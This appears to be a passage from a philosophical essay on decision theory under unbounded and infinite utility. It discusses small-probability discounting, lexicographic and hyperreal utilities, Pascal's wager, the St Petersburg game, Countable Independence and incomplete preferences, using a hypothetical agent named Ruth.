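Ignored risks can become serious when choices are repeated. If Ruth ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of death each time she accepts a small treat, accepting 20,000 treats gives her about a 63% chance of dying. Smith and Monton reply that she should evaluate similar choices together. This is sensible advice for the treats, but it doesn't help with the rescue ship, where there is no series of similar choices to combine.

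The same problem arises between people. Kosonen imagines many asteroid defence systems, each with a different operator and a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid. If every operator ignores her chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits, although it would probably have been stopped if they had all fired. If the operators evaluate their choices together, they will fire. But then whether one operator should fire depends on how many others there are, even if she can't affect what they do and their chances of success are independent of hers.

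Discounting small probabilities can also make an act look good for each person even when its overall result will probably be bad. If someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, each person enjoys a moment of excitement and has only a tiny chance of being hit. If they all ignore that chance, the shot looks good for each of them, although the bullet will probably hit someone.

### Treating knowledge as certainty

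Martin Smith and Frank Hong give probability 1 to whatever a person knows, so they don't need a numerical threshold. Ruth presumably knows that a fair coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row. If so, her chance of winning a St Petersburg prize above 2¹⁰⁰ is zero instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the game is worth about 100 lives.

Goodsell doubts that ordinary knowledge amounts to probability 1. Even if Ruth knows in advance that there won't be a hundred tails in a row, she becomes more certain of it when she sees heads on the third toss.

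His dartboard gamble, which offers larger prizes for regions the dart is less likely to hit, is also hard for Smith and Hong to exclude. If they say Ruth is certain that the dart will hit one of finitely many points, then she should bet everything she has against a chocolate bar that it will hit one of them, which seems absurd. They could instead say that nobody could face the gamble, but what Ruth knows about where darts land has no obvious connection with the prizes someone might attach to each region.

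Kosonen also describes a money pump against this view. One lottery ticket pays a huge prize for guessing all seven numbers, and another pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. Suppose Ruth knows that the seven-number ticket will lose but doesn't know this about the five-number ticket, which she holds. If she gets five numbers right, someone will offer to swap the tickets. By then she will no longer know that the seven-number ticket will lose, so she will accept. But she now regards the seven-number ticket as worthless, so she pays to prevent the offer, even though she could have declined it.

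Defenders could avoid this problem by holding that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Ruth then couldn't know that the seven-number ticket will lose while suspecting that she might stop knowing it. Many philosophers also deny that people know a lottery ticket will lose merely because it is very likely to. But if Ruth can't have knowledge of this kind, she can't use the view to dismiss the larger St Petersburg prizes.

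### Can a utility function represent the result?

A discounter uses utilities in her calculations, but if she ignores small chances in simple gambles, no utility function represents her ranking. The rescue ship example proves this. Let saving nobody have utility 0, saving a thousand people utility S, and saving ten million utility T. Ruth prefers the bold rescue once the ship has arrived, so T/1,000 must be greater than S. She prefers the safe rescue before the ship sails, so S/100 must be greater than T/100,000, which means S is greater than T/1,000. No values of S and T satisfy both conditions, whether or not utility is bounded.

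On the knowledge-based view, by contrast, Ruth ranks gambles by expected utility at any one time, using probabilities that treat what she knows as certain. But the usual rule for learning from evidence can never raise a probability from zero. If she gives probability zero to guessing all seven numbers correctly and then learns that five are right, she must either break that rule or go on treating the seven-number ticket as worthless.

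## Can reflected values be ordered without real-number utilities?

If Ruth ignores small chances, no utility function can represent how she ranks gambles. Infinite value also rules out a real-number representation, but she may still be able to rank every gamble. Her reflected values only have to determine which of two options is better, and an ordering can do that without giving each option a real number.

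### Ranking by the greater good first

Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, relative to staying home. These are the only three outcomes. Maggie prefers whichever gamble gives her the higher chance of the aquarium or, if those chances are equal, the higher chance of the park.

| Maggie's ranking | Aquarium | Park | Home |
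|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.201 | 0 | 0.799 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

This kind of ordering is called lexicographic, because a dictionary looks at a word's second letter only when the first letters match.

Maggie violates only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Continuity, which fails whenever an outcome has infinite value. She can rank any two gambles, and her ranking is transitive. Independence holds because mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shrinks the differences between their chances without reversing them. If one gamble's chance of the aquarium is higher by 0.1, it is still higher, by 0.05, after each gamble is mixed equally with the third.

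We can still describe Maggie as maximising expected utility if each utility is a pair of numbers. The aquarium is (1, 0), the park is (0, 1) and home is (0, 0). We average the first numbers and the second numbers separately, then compare the first averages and use the second only to break ties. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that this works in general. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that a ranking that satisfies the other three axioms has an expected-utility representation even without Continuity, but the utilities are lists of numbers compared lexicographically. If Continuity holds too, one number is enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025).

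### Pascal's wager

Suppose Ruth regards an eternal life of bliss as infinitely better than any number of ordinary lives. One plan would save a million people. Another would save nobody but add one in 10³⁰ to the chance that someone lives in bliss forever. She must choose the second plan. Two real options will rarely give exactly the same chance of an infinite good, so ordinary lives will hardly ever affect what she should do.

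Pascal's wager is the classic case. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, sets out its payoffs in this form:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite | finite |
| Wager against God | finite | finite |

Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out a flaw in Pascal's argument for wagering for God. If God's existence has any ordinary positive probability, wagering for God seems to have infinite expected utility and wagering against only finite expected utility. But someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of ∞ is still ∞, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does anything else that might lead her to wager for God later.

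Lexicographic utility ranks wagering outright above tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because wagering outright gives twice the chance of salvation. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) gets the same ranking by using ratios of utilities. Relative to an ordinary life, salvation is infinitely better than any finite good, but an even chance of salvation is worth exactly half as much as salvation. Bartha's theory keeps the usual axioms except Continuity.

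The wager also assumes that only one source offers an infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention supreme pleasure machines that would give infinite utility whatever a person believed, and a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If these rewards are all equally good, Ruth has to find the way of life with the highest total chance of getting one of them. That might not be a religious life, and a tiny shift in her opinion about the machines could change which life is best.

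### Hyperreal and surreal utilities

Two number systems let us calculate directly with infinite values. One is the hyperreal numbers, which include all the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones, and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. If H is an infinite hyperreal, then H + 1 is greater than H, H/2 is less than H, and 1/H is greater than zero but less than every positive real number. If eternal life has utility H, a 1% chance of it is worth H/100, which is less than H but still infinite.

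Herzberg proves a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for these utilities. He replaces Continuity with a weaker condition that allows the probabilities in a mixture to be infinitesimal. A 1/H chance of eternal life is then exactly as good as a sure outcome with utility 1. To use the theorem, Ruth must be able to rank gambles with infinitesimal chances, and it's not obvious that she would learn how by reflecting.

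Infinitesimal chances can also weaken the wager. If Ruth gives God's existence a probability of 1/H, wagering for God gains her an expected utility of only about 1, which an ordinary good could outweigh. Herzberg's version of the argument therefore assumes that the probability isn't infinitesimal. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) gives axioms for a theory in which utilities can be infinite or infinitesimal and probabilities can be infinitesimal. One attraction of this theory is that a dart can have a positive chance of hitting each point on a board.

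Critics object that nothing about salvation justifies giving it the infinite value H instead of 2H. Herzberg replies that we have the same freedom in choosing any unit of utility. His reply works if salvation is the only infinite good. If there are two, the ratio of their values affects how an agent should trade a chance of one against a chance of the other, so she can't choose both values freely.

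Another objection, a historical one, is that Pascal writes as if nothing finite could add to salvation, yet H + 1 is greater than H. The wager seems to require a value that stays the same when we add to it but shrinks when we halve it, and Hájek doubted that any value could do both. Herzberg constructs a number system whose largest value does. But he also questions whether salvation is impossible to improve, since a saved person would presumably be happier if the people she loved were saved too.

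John Conway's surreal numbers form an even larger system, which includes an infinite number ω, along with ω − 1, ω/2, ω² and the square root of ω. Herzberg could not see how to prove an expected-utility theorem for them. Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio later proved one in *Surreal Decisions* (2021), and showed that their theory respects dominance even when values are infinite.

If gambles have finitely many outcomes and ordinary probabilities, lexicographic lists can represent any ranking that either system produces, because the ranking still satisfies the three axioms in Hausner's theorem. The new numbers make infinite values easier to calculate with, but they leave Ruth just as preoccupied with the chance of eternal life.

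### Why no value fits the St Petersburg game

Russell shows that dropping the Archimedean axiom doesn't resolve the difficulty with the St Petersburg game, even if we try to use one of these infinite numbers as the game's utility. Hájek and Nover had suggested in 2008 that dropping the axiom might resolve it.

With lives as prizes, the game is better than every finite number of lives but worse than any sure outcome that is better than all of them. So no sure outcome is exactly as good as the game, whether its value is a real number, a hyperreal, a surreal or a list. Even an outcome worth an infinite number smaller than H, such as H/2 or the square root of H, would be better than the game.

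Some gambles have no equivalent outcome only because the available outcomes happen not to include one. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to someone who values every dollar equally. No coin is worth that amount, but a mint could make one. By contrast, no outcome we could add would be worth exactly as much as the St Petersburg game.

Russell and Isaacs turn this into a test, the Extended Outcome Principle. A ranking passes if we can add imaginary outcomes until every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome, and the enlarged ranking still satisfies Independence and dominance. Any theory that ranks gambles by utilities calculated from the probabilities and utilities of their outcomes will pass if it satisfies those two conditions, because we can treat the utilities themselves as the imaginary outcomes. Ruth's ranking fails, so no theory of this form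 can represent it, whatever kind of number it uses.

A theory can still assign a hyperreal value to the game, as *Evaluating the Infinite* does, but it must then either rule out any sure outcome with that value or give up dominance. Chen and Rubio's theorem covers only finitely many states of the world, so it doesn't cover the game.

This doesn't show that Ruth's preferences are mistaken. She can still rank the game against lives and against eternal bliss, and DTU shows how such a ranking can be consistent. Russell and Isaacs's case against her preferences is based on Countable Independence, a version of the countable sure-thing principle that applies to gambles described by their probabilities.

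### Bounded at every level

Countable Independence and the Extended Outcome Principle turn out to be equivalent. Russell and Isaacs prove that if a ranking of gambles with finitely or countably many outcomes is complete and transitive, the following conditions are all equivalent:

- It satisfies Countable Independence.
- It satisfies the Extended Outcome Principle.
- It satisfies ordinary Independence and a condition called Limitedness.
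- We can represent it with lexicographically ordered sequences of bounded real numbers.

The last condition gives each outcome a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1. We compare two gambles by averaging their first numbers, then their second numbers, and so on until the averages differ. Each average exists because the numbers are bounded. Maggie's ranking needs only two numbers per outcome, but some rankings need infinitely many, and some need further numbers after an infinite sequence.

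We can derive the Extended Outcome Principle from Countable Independence by treating every gamble as an imaginary outcome. A gamble whose prizes are other gambles is then worth the same as the overall mixture of those gambles, and Countable Independence ensures that the ranking still respects dominance when it includes these imaginary outcomes.

The Extended Outcome Principle excludes any gamble that is better than all its outcomes. Suppose such a gamble were worth v. By dominance, replacing each of its outcomes with an imaginary outcome worth v would make the gamble better. But the imaginary outcomes are supposed to leave its value unchanged, and a gamble that always gives v is worth just v.

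Limitedness rules out the sequences from which we could build such gambles. Under this condition, there is no infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to the same baseline. As in Christiano's proofs, one gamble is at least twice as good as another if an even chance of getting the first gamble or the baseline is at least as good as getting the second gamble.

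Maggie's preferences satisfy Limitedness even though she has an infinite value. Suppose she starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the park. That chance can double nine times, to 0.512. The next gamble in the sequence must include some chance of the aquarium. If that chance is one in a million, it can double nineteen times, to about 0.524, and then the sequence must end. Starting from smaller chances makes the sequence longer but still finite.

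Now suppose there is also an outcome infinitely better than the aquarium, another infinitely better than that, and so on without end. A gamble with some chance of each is better than any outcome it might give, because its chance of the next one is enough to outweigh that outcome. Countable Independence forbids this. In the St Petersburg game, we could avoid the problem by making the larger prizes much less likely. That doesn't help here, because each outcome outweighs the last at any positive probability.

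Values can therefore have many levels, each mattering infinitely more than those below it. There must be a highest level, but there need not be a lowest. Countable Independence allows someone to care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. It also allows all future Mondays to take priority over all future Tuesdays, with earlier days taking priority within each group. It does not allow each day to matter infinitely more than the day before. Russell and Isaacs find this structure surprising and don't try to defend it by intuition; it follows from Countable Independence.

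Countable Independence and the Archimedean axiom together require bounded real-number utilities. Russell calls it an "overreaction" to insist on such utilities when the Archimedean axiom is in doubt.

But this is little help to Ruth, whose trouble comes from finite numbers of lives. Suppose she puts eternal bliss first and the number of ordinary lives second. Any two gambles with no chance of eternal bliss tie on bliss, so she ranks them by lives exactly as before, and the St Petersburg game raises the same problem. To satisfy Countable Independence, she has to bound the value of ordinary lives as well, and the objections about chocolate bars and trillions of lives apply again.

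An agent might try to avoid a bound by treating large numbers of lives as infinitely better than small numbers. A similar ranking could explain why Methuselah would trade a dollar for tiny chances of a longer life. If fifty extra years are infinitely better than a dollar, he will prefer any chance of them to the dollar, so his preferences don't require unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs rule out this reading by assuming that no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar.

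The assumption is reasonable. Without it, Methuselah should never spend a dollar on coffee if that dollar could buy even the slightest extra chance of fifty more years. Ruth would have to accept that if a million lives are infinitely better than one, then at some point between one and a million, adding a single life makes the total infinitely better. Multiplying the value by a finite amount a million times could not make it infinite. It is hard to believe that any particular life makes that difference.

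### Values that leave some options unranked

The equivalence theorem assumes completeness, which Ruth's reflected values may lack. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that rationality doesn't obviously require a person to rank every pair of options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between a military career and the priesthood. Someone may think neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher military salary would settle the matter, but it often doesn't. On one common interpretation, the careers are then incomparable. Other interpretations are that one career is better but we can't tell which, that it is vague which is better, or that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

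We can represent incomplete values with a set of utility functions instead of just one. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high according to every function in the set. If two functions put the gambles in opposite orders, the gambles are unranked. Such a ranking always satisfies Independence, because each function does. But a ranking that satisfies Independence must also satisfy some form of continuity to be representable this way, and *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) investigates exactly when such a representation exists. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) uses a more general framework that covers both incomplete and lexicographic values.

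Ruth could use a set of bounded utility functions with different scales instead of choosing a single scale, such as 10¹⁰ or 10⁵⁰. Suppose her set contains the function for every scale from 10¹⁰ upwards.

| Choice | With 10¹⁰ | With 10⁵⁰ | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life, or a 0.999 chance of ten | the chance of ten | the chance of ten | the chance of ten is better |
| 10¹⁰ lives, or an even chance of 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ lives | the even chance | unranked |
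| A billion lives, or a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of 10⁵⁰ | the billion lives | the long shot | unranked |

All the functions agree about ordinary choices. Each is bounded, so the whole ranking satisfies the countable sure-thing principle. The St Petersburg game is better than 33 lives but unranked against any larger number because, whatever the number, a function with a large enough scale favours the game. Ruth has no preference between some sure goods and some long shots, as Tarsney recommends.

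One drawback is that she no longer judges a 1/n chance of n lives to be exactly as good as one life for every n. She is also still permitted to choose the chocolate bar over 99 trillion lives, though she is no longer required to. And a series of permitted choices can leave her with a worse outcome. She could swap a billion lives for the long shot, then swap the long shot for a billion lives minus one. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they lose a life.

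She also needs a rule for choosing among unranked options. On one rule, she may choose any option that some function in the set ranks highest. On a more permissive rule, which Aumann suggested, she may choose any option that no other option beats on every function. For example, if some functions rank a sure thing first, a compromise second and a long shot last, and the rest reverse this order, only the second rule allows the compromise.

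Infinite goods can be incomparable too. Suppose two religions promise different kinds of eternal happiness, and Ruth can't say which is better. Her set might contain one lexicographic function that ranks the first reward highest and another that ranks the second highest. Converting from one religion to the other would raise the chance of one reward and lower the chance of the other, so the options are unranked. Saving a million people along the way wouldn't change this, because under each function ordinary lives matter only when the options give the same chance of the top reward.

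A cruder approach treats all infinitely valuable gambles as incomparable. It therefore implies no preference between the St Petersburg game and the sweetened version that always saves one extra person. Someone who already expects to save infinitely many lives might reply that she has no reason to want more. That reply is weak here, because the game always saves a finite number of people, and the extra person would always have died otherwise.

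### Lederman's apples and oranges

Sets of utility functions lead to another conflict when the outcomes themselves are incomparable. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but can't always compare the two. She doesn't think that gaining four apples and losing two oranges is better than, worse than, or as good as keeping what she has. The same is true of losing two apples and gaining four oranges.

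Now someone offers to toss a coin to decide which trade she makes. On average, she would gain one apple and one orange, which she would like, so the coin toss seems better than keeping what she has. But whichever way the coin lands, she will make a trade that she doesn't consider better than not trading.

Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This implies that she should not prefer the coin toss. When preferences are complete, the principle follows from ordinary dominance reasoning, and nobody disputes it.

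With incomplete preferences, Lederman shows that it conflicts with Independence. Suppose the consumer is indifferent to an even chance of gaining or losing four apples, and likewise for oranges. By Independence, she is also indifferent to an equal mixture of the two bets. The mixture has four results, each with probability 1/4, and we can improve two of them:

| Original result | Improved result |
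|---|---|
| gain 4 apples | no change |
| lose 4 apples | lose 4 apples, gain 4 oranges |
| gain 4 oranges | no change |
| lose 4 oranges | lose 4 oranges, gain 4 apples |

The improved mixture is better than keeping what she has, and we can regroup its rows. In the first and last rows, she gains four apples and has an even chance of losing four oranges or none, which is as good to her as gaining four apples and losing two oranges. In the middle rows, she gains four oranges and has an even chance of losing four apples or none, which is as good to her as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. So by Independence, an even chance of the two original trades is better than keeping what she has, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

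The consumer needn't be risk-neutral. Lederman proves a similar result for people who are risk-averse about apples or oranges, as long as a weak continuity condition holds and every gamble over one fruit is as good as some sure amount of that fruit. The consumer can also be willing to make many other trades between the fruits. The proof requires only a pair of trades like these that she can't rank against what she has.

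Suppose a set contains one function that counts only apples and another that counts only oranges. Both assign 1 to the coin toss and 0 to keeping what she has, so she should toss the coin according to either function. But the toss gets its value from a different result in each.

The philosopher Caspar Hare has described two rules that have different results here. The first is to choose what some function ranks highest, which means she must toss the coin. The second allows her to use a different function for each way the coin could land. She can count only oranges if the toss would give her apples, and only apples if it would give her oranges. The toss then ranks below what she already has however the coin lands, so she may keep what she has.

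Negative Dominance is persuasive for a single toss, because the player gets only one of the possible results. But if she plays a hundred times, she will almost certainly end up with more apples and more oranges. Someone who accepts Negative Dominance and turns down each game separately will miss this gain, though she can consistently accept all hundred games as a package.

Lederman responds by developing a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence. This would be a serious drawback for Ruth, since Independence is what justifies ranking simple gambles by expected utility. Her set of bounded functions avoids the conflict as long as she cares only about numbers of lives. The functions then all order outcomes the same way and differ only in how they treat risk. If every outcome of one gamble is at least as good as every outcome of another, they all rank the first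 gamble at least as high. The conflict returns if she can't compare some outcomes, such as lives saved and people taught to read, or two kinds of eternal happiness.

### Giving up preferences over gambles

Each of Christiano's proofs assumes that a person's preferences cover every probability distribution over outcomes. He suggests, more drastically, that someone committed to unbounded utilities might do best to drop this assumption and stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty at all. People face situations in which they don't know what will happen, rather than probability distributions as such, and they could have preferences about those situations directly.

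He did not work out a replacement, which would have to serve several purposes that gambles now serve. One is measuring value, since Ruth's utilities came from her preferences between gambles. Without such preferences, she couldn't say that her utilities are unbounded unless she had another measure, such as how strongly she desires each outcome.

The replacement must also avoid the same contradictions. Describing options by their outcomes in each possible state of the world isn't enough. Savage described them this way, and derived probabilities from preferences instead of assuming them, but his axioms still require bounded utility. If Ruth's preferences about uncertain situations were orderly enough to yield probabilities and unbounded utilities, they would conflict with the countable sure-thing principle in the same ways.

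The replacement still has to agree with expected utility in ordinary cases. Ruth still needs to know which rescue plan to choose if a storm is as likely as calm weather. One suggestion in the discussion of Christiano's proofs is that utilities and probabilities may be useful only locally, once someone has reduced a decision to a few possible results, while her values as a whole take a quite different form. Nobody there said what that form would be, and one participant doubted that any substitute for probabilities would be satisfactory.

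Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance for infinite mixtures, which would let Ruth keep her probabilities. He still found the idea jarring but could at least imagine it.
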